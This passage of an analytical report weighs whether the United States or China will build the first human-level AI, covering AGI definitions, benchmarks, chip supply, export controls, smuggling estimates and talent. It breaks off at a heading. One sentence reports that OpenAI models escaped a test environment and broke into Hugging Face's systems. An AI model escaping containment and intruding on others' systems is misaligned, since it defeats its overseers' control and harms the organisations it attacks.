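# Which country will build the first human-level AI, and how much the location of programming talent matters

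## What counts as human-level, as first, and as a country's AI

Human-level AI, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI), can do most intellectual work about as well as a skilled person. Several companies say they intend to build it, and governments increasingly treat who builds it first as a matter of national power. That concern dates back to at least the 1990s. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, traces an early definition to a 1997 work on international security, which described systems "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence.

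People disagree about whether the race to build human-level AI, or AGI, is already over. When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters "Welcome to the AGI era" (Axios, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, agreed that AGI had arrived. Others did not, and OpenAI's own chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society. Much of this disagreement is about what the terms mean, so they need to be defined before the countries can be compared.

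### Three measures of human-level

One approach is to test machines much as psychologists test people. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), whose contributors include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores models from 0% to 100% on ten cognitive abilities. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of 2025, scored 57%. The writer Benjamin Todd notes in *Do we already have AGI?* that GPT-5 came close to people in knowledge, reading, writing and mathematics but fell far short in memory, speed, vision and hearing.

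The results differ on another test, ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% when it could use OpenAI's own method of preserving its earlier reasoning, and 62.7% at best when it could carry forward only its written notes. With OpenAI's method, it also needed fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize, which makes the test, still declined to call the model AGI. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it points out that the games have fixed rules and closed goals, which the real world mostly lacks.

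The second measure is paid work, and AI is further behind on it. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Remote Labor Index tests AI on 240 real freelance projects, from floor plans to animated advertisements, which represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page. Human judges compare the AI's work on each project with a paid professional's. When the index appeared in October 2025, the best AI matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects. By the following summer, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

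Newer models do better on office tasks but still fall short of the standard that the research institute Epoch AI sets for an employee. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models the institute's own regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research, and the two best models averaged 65%. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models in a later round met Epoch's standard for an employee. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, argue that the tasks in such tests are too neatly defined and self-contained to represent a whole job, so even a high score would not show that a model could do one.

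The remaining measure is whether AI can do AI research unaided. Todd singles this out because AI that improves AI could speed up all later progress, and because it might arrive before AI that can do most other jobs. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist already describes GPT-6 Astra as an automated research intern, which is still some way from an unaided researcher.

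These measures can yield different dates. Fortune (2026) reported two forecasts made at Davos in January 2026, which were of slightly different things. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected AI to replace the work of all software developers within a year, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind gave AGI a 50% chance within the decade. RAND Europe's *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, which uses a definition close to OpenAI's, finds it plausible that AGI will emerge between 2030 and 2040, or earlier.

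Different countries could also come first under different measures. A company could reach the research standard inside its own data centre with a model that is very bad at floor plans. To reach the paid-work standard, it would need a model that is cheap, dependable and good with ordinary software, and a country that trailed in research might conceivably reach that standard first. From here on, "human-level AI" means the broad standard, which is doing most intellectual work about as well as a skilled person. Automated AI research is a separate milestone that may come sooner.

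### Why one model can pass and fail

The measures give different results because AI's current abilities are so uneven. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) shows this with 544 questions that people find easy. One asks how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, and another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Each original question has three close variants. At least three out of four people solved each original, typically in about a minute. The researchers, who work at Google, also kept only questions that some AI model had already got wrong, so the exam is a set of known weak spots rather than a fair sample of easy tasks.

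The researchers put each question six times to 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. The researchers then calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, or sixteen right answers in a row. The same five models averaged 85.8% on that measure.

GPT-6.2 Astra, the top scorer, was right 97.8% of the time. If its errors fell at random, its chance of sixteen right answers in a row would be about 70% (0.978^16). Its actual score was 92.4%, because it tends to fail the same few questions every time and answer the rest consistently. Other models are less consistent. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from answers that changed between tries.

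The models' main weakness is visual perception, which accounted for 73% of their wrong answers. More reasoning barely helps with these errors. Lowering the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon reduced its strict score by 42 percentage points on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but by only 3 on vision tasks. People have roughly the opposite profile. They did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always get right, and found counting objects, which the models did badly, among the easiest tasks.

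Nobody asked people for sixteen right answers in a row, so the 85.8% figure can't show how far AI still is from people. On single answers, individual people got 90.8% of the original questions right, which is below the best models, even though the exam was built from AI's mistakes. Whether the models are at human level here depends on whether one wants them to be right on average or every time, as an employer may well want.

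Which models lead also depends on the measure. Claude Fable 5.2 is one of the two top models on Epoch AI's general capability index, but it ranks ninth on the exam by Kelly and colleagues' strict score. All 18 models tested belong to American companies, so the exam doesn't show how Chinese models compare.

### Built first or released first

A company has its best model before its customers do. OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra to add safety tests, after deciding that the model's hacking abilities might cross the company's "critical" threshold. It then gave the model to a limited number of organisations, promised it to paying customers within days, and kept the strongest hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers. The model's arrival could therefore be dated to any of several days.

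Unreleased models can matter. In July 2026 it emerged that OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Developers can also use unreleased models for their own research. This report therefore uses "first" to mean the first system to exist, wherever it runs.

The drawback of this choice is that outsiders may not be able to tell when it happens. Public releases come later, and judging by them favors companies that release quickly. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), says that AGI's emergence may be neither a discrete event nor observable. In that case, two governments could each sincerely believe that their own country had got there first.

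### What makes an AI American or Chinese

In a hypothetical but fairly ordinary case, a company headquartered in San Francisco trains a model in a data centre in Abu Dhabi. Nvidia designed the chips in California and TSMC made them in Taiwan. Most of the research team grew up in China, India or Europe.

The model is American if we go by the developer's headquarters, and Emirati if we go by the site of the data centre. The staff's origins don't point to a single country. The source of the chips would make the model Taiwanese, but it would also make nearly every other leading model Taiwanese, since TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. The report assigns a model to every country where at least one of the model's authors has an institutional affiliation. That works for tallies, but it can count one model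 for two countries, so it is no use for naming a single winner.

Each of these facts gives somebody leverage. The Emirates could cut off the power or seize the building. Taiwan could hold back next year's chips, and the engineers could go home and take what they know with them. But only the United States government can order the company to withhold the model or stop work on it. It already uses this kind of power. In July 2026, the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *AI打工大排行* that US export controls (government limits on supplying technology abroad) had interrupted the Remote Labor Index's testing of Claude Fable 5 after 218 of the 240 projects.

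An AI will therefore count as belonging to the country with legal authority over its developer, which makes the invented model American. Sometimes two governments have some authority over the same developer. Google DeepMind, for example, has its headquarters in London and an American parent company. In such cases, the AI will count as belonging to the parent company's country, so DeepMind's models count as American.

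### How a frontier model is made

A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. To develop one, researchers first train many small models, changing one thing at a time, and check whether gains at small scale hold at larger scales. They do this because the full-size training run costs too much to repeat and most of the ideas they try will not hold up.

Meanwhile other staff assemble the data: text, computer code and images, from which they strip duplicates and junk. Leading models learn from tens of trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Quality counts as well as quantity. Stanford HAI credits careful curation for the results of Olmo 3.1 Think, a model with almost 90 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4 and comparable scores on several tests. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it has learned.)

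The next step is pre-training, in which the model repeatedly predicts the next token in the data, compares its prediction with the real one, and adjusts its parameters slightly to reduce the error. This sometimes takes more than 100 days. OpenAI used over 100,000 chips at a site in Texas to train GPT-6 Astra. The chips have to exchange results constantly, so a fault in one can hold up the others.

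Pre-training produces a model that can continue a text but is not yet a good assistant. Developers refine it with examples of good answers and with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. The developer then runs the model for users, which within months can use more energy than the training did.

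Three overlapping groups of people do this work. Researchers decide which experiments to run and interpret the results. Systems programmers write the specialised code that splits one training run across tens of thousands of chips and restarts it after a failure, which few people can do well. Ordinary software developers build the data pipelines, practice tasks for reinforcement learning, internal tools and commercial products.

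"Programming talent" means everyone who can build software at a professional level, most of whom have never trained a large model. Talent studies usually count a much smaller group, people whose papers were accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. This report calls them "top-tier AI researchers". A country can have many programmers but few of these researchers. The mix of work is also changing because models now do some of the engineering. For example, Latent.Space's testers had GPT-6 Astra choose and train models, label data and debug whole systems.

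### The inputs, and the main answers

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train, test and run models. A common unit is the H100-equivalent, the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. According to Stanford HAI, the world had about 17.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and the total had grown by a factor of 3.3 each year since 2022.

Talent is the people just described. Ideas are the methods they discover, listed separately because a method can spread through a published paper or a departing employee while its inventor stays put. Much of the data comes from the public web, which is a shared resource, and companies buy or make the rest. Money pays for compute and salaries, but there are limits to what it can do. Stanford HAI (2026) reports that the United States outspends every other country on AI but has more trouble attracting top talent than it used to.

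People disagree about which of these inputs is scarce enough to decide the outcome. Those who expect the United States to be first think the deciding input is compute, and that American companies have the most of it. Others expect China to be first because they think skilled people are decisive, and that enough of them can work around a shortage of chips. A third group expects no clear winner, because the definition of human-level AI is vague and developers in different countries may meet it within months of one another. Sceptics say the location of programmers matters less each year because AI now writes so much of the code.

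## The case for the United States: computing power decides

People who expect the United States to build human-level AI first usually begin with its share of the world's AI chips. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) makes the strongest version of this argument, calling compute "the most important ingredient for developing frontier AI models". It accepts that talent, data and new methods also matter, but holds that "each of those inputs is irrelevant if the compute is insufficient". Anthropic has a stake in the argument, since it competes with Chinese developers and wants the US government to cut off more of their chip supply.

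In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025, Chris McGuire also argues that the American edge "rests on one foundation: access to advanced computing power", and that China is equal or ahead in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity. If he is right, losing its lead in chips would leave the United States with no other advantage.

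### How compute becomes a lead

For more than a decade, models have improved fairly predictably as developers trained them with more compute, and Anthropic attributes most of the past gains to the added compute alone. According to McGuire, the compute used in a frontier training run has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018. A developer that can't keep adding chips at about that rate falls behind.

Developers also need compute for experiments. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, estimate that the final training run may take a fifth or less of the compute used to develop a new model. The rest goes to earlier trial runs and later refinement. A developer with more chips can try more ideas, so it should find better methods sooner. Anthropic expects this effect to grow as AI models do more of the research.

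AI companies use the same chips to serve customers and to train models, so a company that is short of chips has to choose between serving its customers and building its next model. The money customers pay also helps the company buy more chips.

This reasoning is weakest where it moves from a country's total computing power to a single developer's. One company will presumably build the first human-level AI, and several rival companies share the American chips. China could have far fewer chips overall and still gather enough in one place for a competitive training run. National totals are therefore weak evidence of which country will be first, unless the gap between them is very large.

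### Where the chips are

According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page, 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China, a ratio of roughly seven to one. Epoch AI used customs records and estimates of China's own production to work out where AI chips ended up.

A separate Epoch count, by owner, puts China's share at only about 5%. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) explains that this count relies on company disclosures and outside analysts' estimates. Companies do not disclose smuggled chips, and smuggling seems to account for most of the difference. Epoch's figures imply that by the end of 2025 China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own factories, or 5% to 6% of the world's total. Adding the 660,000 that Epoch thinks smugglers brought in raises the share to about 9%.

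Neither count shows who uses the chips. When a Chinese company rents servers in Malaysia, the customs count assigns the chips to Malaysia and the ownership count assigns them to the servers' owner. Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on American chips in South-East Asia, according to Financial Times reporting that Anthropic cites. China may also have more chips at home than analysts can see, because figures for Chinese AI clusters cover only verified systems and are therefore lower bounds (Federal Reserve, 2026). But even if China's real share were double the customs figure, the United States would have more than three times as much.

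### Money on both sides

American companies are also outspending Chinese ones. According to International Energy Agency figures in ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026), capital spending by five large technology companies passed $400 billion in 2025, and the agency expected it to rise another 75% in 2026. McGuire reports that American cloud companies invest seven times as much in AI data centres as their Chinese competitors, and that Goldman Sachs expects the ratio to reach nine by 2027.

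Revenue is just as lopsided. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Investors can make up some of the difference. In mid-2026 they put $3.5 billion into Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, at a valuation of $35 billion, which is about what it cost to build one American data centre, Colossus 2.

The spending gap should not be counted as a separate American advantage, though. McGuire argues that Chinese companies spend little mainly because they can't get the chips to fill more data centres. If so, much of the gap would close once they could.

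### Huawei's chips and the memory bottleneck

China's best hope of replacing American chips is Huawei, its leading designer of AI processors. In *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?*, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker. Measured by rated speed, its output is equivalent to 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million, which puts Huawei at just under 4% of Nvidia's total. At the top of Epoch's uncertainty range, the figure is 6%.

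McGuire estimated a similar 4% for 2026 and 2% for 2027, using assumptions that deliberately favoured Huawei. Anthropic uses the same two figures, so its use of them isn't additional evidence. Epoch instead calculated how many chips Huawei could equip with memory.

Memory currently holds Huawei back. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor. Slower memory leaves the processor waiting for data. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million of these stacks from foreign suppliers before American controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch expects them to use up the stockpile in 2026. Of Huawei's 1.5 million chips for the year, only about 240,000 use high-bandwidth memory from Chinese factories. Another 750,000 use a slower type, and the remaining 510,000 depend on stockpiled or smuggled stacks.

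If Huawei relied only on Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output would stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory as Chinese factories can give Huawei and gets 2.7 times as much compute from each gigabyte, so the overall gap is nearly 200 to 1. Epoch expects Chinese factories to narrow the memory gap to 11 to 1 by 2028. But Nvidia's newer chips should by then get nine times as much compute from each gigabyte as Huawei's, so the overall gap would still be about 100 to 1. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as Chinese factories could supply in 2028, which Epoch calls implausible, it would reach only 11% of Nvidia's output.

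The processors themselves will be harder to improve. Export controls keep the most advanced chip-printing machines out of China, so Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, fits about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC does for Nvidia. Epoch expects this to last until at least 2030, with Huawei's chips three to four years behind Nvidia's throughout.

Some evidence has shown China catching up. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, found that the best Chinese chip had gone from about a tenth of the speed of its Western rival in 2018 to a third in 2025. In Epoch's newer comparison, Nvidia is almost seven times ahead now and is projected to be about 17 times ahead next year. The results differ partly because the 2025 comparison used 16-bit arithmetic and the newer one uses 4-bit, a less precise and faster format in which Nvidia is much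 further ahead.

Huawei could also make up for some of the weakness of its individual chips. It plans to link 8,192 of them into a single system, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack, and its software could improve quickly as more Chinese developers use it. Epoch takes both possibilities seriously but has not yet seen production results strong enough to count on either.

Comparing these two companies leaves out others in both countries. On the American side, Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's own AI chips in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page. That is more than twice Huawei's output for the whole year. China also has smaller designers such as Cambricon, which shipped an estimated 142,000 chips in 2025.

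### Horinger and Colossus 2

Individual data centres show the same gap. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* page. The estimate is based on satellite pictures, company statements and a model of how much power the cooling equipment can support. Epoch's analysts judged that one building had started operating because cars were parked outside and the colours on its cooling fans were blurred, which indicates that the blades were turning.

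Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2, which SpaceX's AI business runs in Memphis, Tennessee, held 1.11 million H100-equivalents in August 2026. On that estimate, Horinger has about 7% as much compute. Land clearing began at Horinger in October 2023, sixteen months earlier than at Colossus 2.

| | Horinger | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute (H100-equivalents) | 81,000 | 1,112,000 |
| Power for computing equipment | 170 MW | 946 MW |
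| Capital cost | $6.4 billion | $35.8 billion |
| Power per H100-equivalent | 2.1 kW | 0.85 kW |
| Cost per H100-equivalent | $79,000 | $32,000 |

The last two rows come from dividing Epoch's totals. Huawei needs about two and a half times as much electricity and money as SpaceX for each unit of compute, even though it uses its own chips.

Besides Colossus 2, Epoch AI lists four more data centres in the United States with over 750,000 H100-equivalents each. China may have larger sites that analysts have not identified. Trivium China (2026), a research firm, reports that all of Inner Mongolia had about 17% of China's AI compute in May 2026, roughly as much as Colossus 1, the older and smaller of the two Memphis sites. The region plans to expand more than tenfold. Trivium doubts that the plan relies on Nvidia chips, so it probably depends on Chinese factories making enough of their own.

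### Export controls up to December 2026

In October 2022 the United States barred sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's A100, a 2020 design. It tightened the rules a year later and extended them to high-bandwidth memory in December 2024. But in December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government. The H200 has more than six times the processing power of the best chip that Nvidia could previously sell there. McGuire calculated that three million H200s would give China an amount of compute in 2026 that it could not make for itself until 2028 or 2029.

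The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the change into effect in January. Officials now consider each H200 application individually instead of presuming refusal. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the conditions include enough supply for American buyers, testing by an outside laboratory and checks on who will use the chips.

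Large numbers of H200s did not then reach China, partly because of China's own government. According to the news site Tom's Hardware, American regulators require Chinese buyers to use their H200s inside China, while Beijing has told its technology companies to limit Nvidia hardware to their operations abroad. Nvidia has told investors that it is "effectively foreclosed" from China's data-centre market and assumes no revenue from it.

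Chinese companies that could not buy restricted chips could still rent them over the internet, as long as the chips stayed outside China. In November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to stop this with a new rule. According to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*, the rule requires licences to ship advanced chips to Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil. It also makes it harder for data centres anywhere to rent the chips to Chinese customers, and for Chinese chip designers to work with TSMC. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, and McGuire took this as a sign that Commerce had resisted it "to the bitter end".

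Companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut off access, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of work by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. The firm thinks Chinese developers may respond by training their models in China and using data centres abroad to run them for customers. Nvidia has added its own checks, saying on 30 November that companies renting out its chips would have to verify their users' identities and locations, as *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (2026) reports.

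The controls also have a gap in chip-making equipment. Washington is withholding the best chips, but American companies sell China many of the machines it needs to make its own. The three largest American toolmakers earned nearly $19 billion from China in fiscal 2025, according to KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia*.

### How many chips smugglers have moved

No one has a record of smuggled chips, so Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the number from both ends of the trade. At the export end, Epoch counted about 282,000 H100-equivalents in indictments and press investigations. Two cases account for most of them. Prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion, and reporters found that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported about 50,000 more chips than Nvidia could find in Megaspeed's data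 centres.

Epoch then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. It assumed that the authorities and reporters find about a quarter of the total, a rate it based partly on research on tax evasion, and estimated about 530,000. It made a second estimate of about 700,000 by multiplying the likely number of dealers in China by their likely sales. Combining the two estimates gives a median of 660,000, with a 90% chance that the true figure lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

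The range is wide because the detection rate is close to a guess. CNAS and the newsletter ChinaTalk had earlier published similar estimates, but the three are not fully independent, since ChinaTalk built on CNAS's figures and Epoch used part of CNAS's method. Trade statistics are more independent evidence. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

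SemiAnalysis says that restricted Nvidia chips together drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China. If they are as efficient as the chips in Colossus 2, they would amount to around 1.8 million H100-equivalents. That is above Epoch's upper limit, although Epoch's count stops at the end of 2025.

By Epoch's median estimate, smuggled chips make up about a third of China's compute but only 3% of the world's. Stopping the smuggling would therefore cut China's compute sharply but add little to the American total. If China's share by the customs count fell by a third, the American lead would grow from about sevenfold to elevenfold. Anthropic cites a study that projects the same elevenfold lead if the United States tightens its restrictions.

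Anthropic describes two scenarios for 2028. In the first, the United States cuts off China's access to smuggled and rented chips. It also stops distillation, the practice of training a model on another model's answers, which Anthropic says Chinese developers do on a large scale through thousands of fake accounts. American models are then 12 to 24 months ahead, and their lead is growing. In the second, the United States leaves these routes open, and Chinese models trail by only a few months. China then gains ground by adopting cheap, slightly weaker AI faster at home and selling it abroad. Chinese chipmakers do not catch up in either scenario.

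### Does scarcity make China more efficient?

Critics of the controls argue that a shortage of chips forces Chinese developers to use them more efficiently. This argument has some merit. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 104 billion of them for each token, which greatly reduces the computing it needs. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that pre-training took about 2.4 × 10^25 calculations, a quarter of the level at which the US government once required developers to report a model. Some Western commentators nevertheless rate K3 as a frontier model.

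The usual reply is that efficient methods spread. Suppose an American company has seven times as many chips as a Chinese one, and the Chinese company finds a way to get twice as much out of each chip. The American company's advantage falls to three and a half times, but only until it adopts the same method. Anthropic also argues that better methods multiply the value of compute rather than replace it, and that finding them takes compute.

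The strength of the reply depends on how fast methods spread. Chinese developers have tended to publish their models for anyone to download, which makes copying easy, but Anthropic notes that they have begun to keep their best ones private. The reply also holds only if more compute always helps. If a certain amount is enough for human-level AI, having seven times as much only gets a developer there sooner, and efficient methods lower the amount needed, so more developers can reach it.

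### Does China's electricity matter more?

Supporters of the compute view concede that China has plenty of cheap electricity. American data centres often wait for a grid connection, and their chips can't run without power.

Some American companies generate their own power instead of waiting for grid connections. The Colossus 1 and 2 data centers have about 1.5 gigawatts of generating capacity, mostly from their own gas turbines and batteries, and only 300 megawatts of grid power, according to Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* page. Epoch notes that the turbines for Colossus 2 are just across the state line in Mississippi, possibly because approval was quicker there. Colossus 2 went from bare land to 946 megawatts of computing equipment in about 18 months.

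China's inefficient chips also use up part of its advantage in electricity. Matching Colossus 2 with the hardware at Horinger would take about 2.3 gigawatts. For now, China is short of chips rather than power, so extra power stations do little to help it. That could change in the 2030s if Chinese factories begin to make good chips in large numbers, which would make the electricity objection a strong one.

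### Can China train on its own chips?

Blablová and Rahman found that between 2017 and 2024, Chinese developers trained more than 90% of their notable language models on Western hardware. That has begun to change. In 2026 Meituan, a Chinese delivery and local-services company, said it had trained LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 50,000 Chinese chips.

Tech Buzz China and Cunningham checked whether this was plausible. A common rule of thumb estimates the calculations needed for training as six times the number of parameters in use times the number of training tokens. LongCat uses about 48 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 35 trillion tokens, which gives about 10^25 calculations. They estimate that this would take about 33 days on older Huawei chips or similar ones. They conclude that the claim is feasible and consistent with Meituan's other disclosures,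 though Meituan has not said how long the run took or how efficiently it used the chips. LongCat performs at about the level of Google's smaller models, below the frontier.

Speed is the larger problem. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that Nvidia's current system has eight to ten times the training performance of a Huawei chip. Training a model like Kimi K3 would take about 49 days on 50,000 of Huawei's newest chips and about five days on the same number of Nvidia's. A six-week delay on one training run would hardly decide the race, but slower chips also delay the experiments that use most of a developer's compute.

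Chinese developers still seem to prefer Nvidia chips for training. According to Epoch, DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei chips and gave up, even after Huawei sent engineers to help. DeepSeek now plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's newest chips in Inner Mongolia, but TechNode (2026) reports that they are for running models and that DeepSeek has no current plans to train on them. If each chip has half the computing power of an H100, they would add about as much compute as Horinger has today.

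All this counts against the strongest version of the compute argument. Export controls have made training slower and more expensive in China, but they have not prevented it. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has called the shift to Huawei chips a "horrible outcome" for America, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. The worry is that the controls are giving Huawei customers it would not otherwise have, though Nvidia has a commercial interest in selling to those customers itself.

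### Taiwan

The American lead also depends on Taiwan, which China claims. TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip there, and Taiwanese companies such as Foxconn and Quanta build most of the servers that hold them, Tom's Hardware reports. A war or blockade could stop the supply within weeks.

China would suffer too. Epoch AI estimates that it is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruption in semiconductor supply. The estimate uses tables of what industries buy from one another, so it measures damage to the economy and is little help in predicting who would lead in AI.

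The effect on AI would depend mostly on how long the disruption lasted. The United States would keep the chips it already had, roughly 16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 according to Epoch. Huawei would need about 18 years to make that many at its 2026 rate, so a short crisis would preserve the American lead. In a long crisis, American chips would wear out without replacement while Huawei and SMIC kept producing chips at home, and the advantage could pass to China.

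### What would show the compute view wrong

Frontier training compute grows about 4.2-fold a year, so if progress depended only on compute, a country with a seventh as much would be about 16 months behind. Anthropic estimates the actual American lead at "at least several months". That is a loose estimate, but it suggests that China is closer than its compute alone would imply.

People who think computing power decides the race explain China's successes by saying that Chinese developers rent and smuggle chips and distil American models. This may well be correct, but it can explain almost any Chinese success. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, from the newsletter ChinAI, accuses Anthropic of holding its beliefs like religious doctrine and refusing to consider evidence against them.

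The November 2026 rule offers a fairer test of how much compute matters. If it works, Chinese developers will lose much of their rented compute from February 2027. The American lead should then grow towards the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic predicts for 2028, provided Washington also deals with smuggling and distillation. If renting, smuggling and distillation all end and Chinese models still stay only a few months behind, compute matters much less than its advocates think. The evidence for that would be stronger still if a Chinese developer took the lead with a model trained entirely on Chinese chips, or if a run of much larger American training projects produced only slightly better models.

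Even if computing power does decide the outcome, the view could also fail because the facts about chips change. A sign of this would be Huawei's output rising well above 6% of Nvidia's, which would probably mean that Chinese factories had solved the memory problem years ahead of Epoch's forecast.

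## The case for China: skilled people decide

The idea that skilled people could enable China to build human-level AI is older than the dispute over chips. In summer 2009 the American AI researcher Ben Goertzel spent four weeks in China, running a summer school on AGI and working with a laboratory at Xiamen University. He set out the country's strengths and weaknesses and concluded that it had a real chance of leading the world in AGI research.

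He thought Chinese universities taught advanced mathematics and the theory of algorithms very well, and educated people worked long hours for low pay. Chinese funding bodies had none of the distrust of AI that earlier disappointments had left in America. The central government could also quickly put a great deal of money into a technology once it decided it wanted it. But universities kept their disciplines too far apart, and few people knew how to manage a complicated software project. Junior staff often kept quiet when they saw a flaw in a senior colleague's plan. Restrictions on travel and the internet also cut Chinese researchers off from the rest of the field.

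Goertzel therefore argued that China could leap ahead if it attracted enough foreign experts, who would bring experience of running projects and informal research groups. If China failed to lead, he predicted, it would be because it had not recruited and kept them. He was thinking of moving to China at the time and was discussing funding with its universities, so he had a personal interest in the question. His focus on foreign experts now looks too narrow. China has become the United States' only serious rival while using few of them, relying instead on people who trained at home and Chinese researchers who trained abroad and came back.

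Kai-Fu Lee, who ran Google's business in China before investing in Chinese technology companies, made the best-known version of this argument in his book *AI Superpowers* (2018). Lee thought that researchers had already made the main discovery, deep learning, which trains many-layered networks on large amounts of data. He argued that countries now had to apply it, which required many solid engineers more than a few elite researchers. In his view, China had the engineers, along with plenty of data and fiercely competitive entrepreneurs.

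Lee was writing about commercial products such as speech recognition, and he did not expect human-level AI soon. His claim applies to human-level AI only if no discovery as large as deep learning remains to be made. He accepted that another such breakthrough could upset his forecast, and he thought Google was the company best placed to make one.

### From people to models

People who hold this view today argue that new methods come from researchers, and that engineers make them work on real machines. They say China trains more of both than any other country, and that a growing share of them now stay. They therefore expect Chinese developers to have the better methods in time, and expect these to make up for having fewer chips.

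Brookings' 2026 essay *Why China is winning in tech* argues that the contest depends less on chips or subsidies than on the "cultural and structural conditions" that produce technical talent. China now awards more doctorates in science and engineering than the United States, according to the US National Science Board. The essay also blames American culture, saying that many American teenagers think it uncool to be good at mathematics, while in Chinese schools it brings status.

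A common objection is that Chinese schools reward memorising for exams, so a large number of graduates may not include many inventive ones. The author replies that average quality matters little if the best few per cent of a huge system are excellent. That is partly right, but numbers help less than one might expect. Suppose ability follows a bell curve and a developer wants the 200 best people. From 10,000 candidates, it would take the top 2%, who are all at least 2.05 standard deviations above the average. Doubling the pool to 20,000 raises that minimum only to 2.33. A country with twice as many researchers can be somewhat choosier, but it gains much more by training them better.

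Development teams are about that size. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, count 197 contributors to the paper on DeepSeek's V3 model, of whom 148 worked in research and engineering. OpenAI's report on its o1 model lists 265 people. Both countries have far more top-tier AI researchers than several such teams would need.

Zegart and Johnston still regard talent as a challenge to the United States that export controls and spending on compute alone cannot meet. Packer and Huang, writing in Times Higher Education, think that talent, resources and close ties between universities and industry could give China the edge, especially as President Trump's policies make the United States less attractive. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) also credits China with a "deep bench" of AI engineers, but it rates American hardware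 as the most important advantage either country has and puts the United States ahead overall.

### Counting the top researchers

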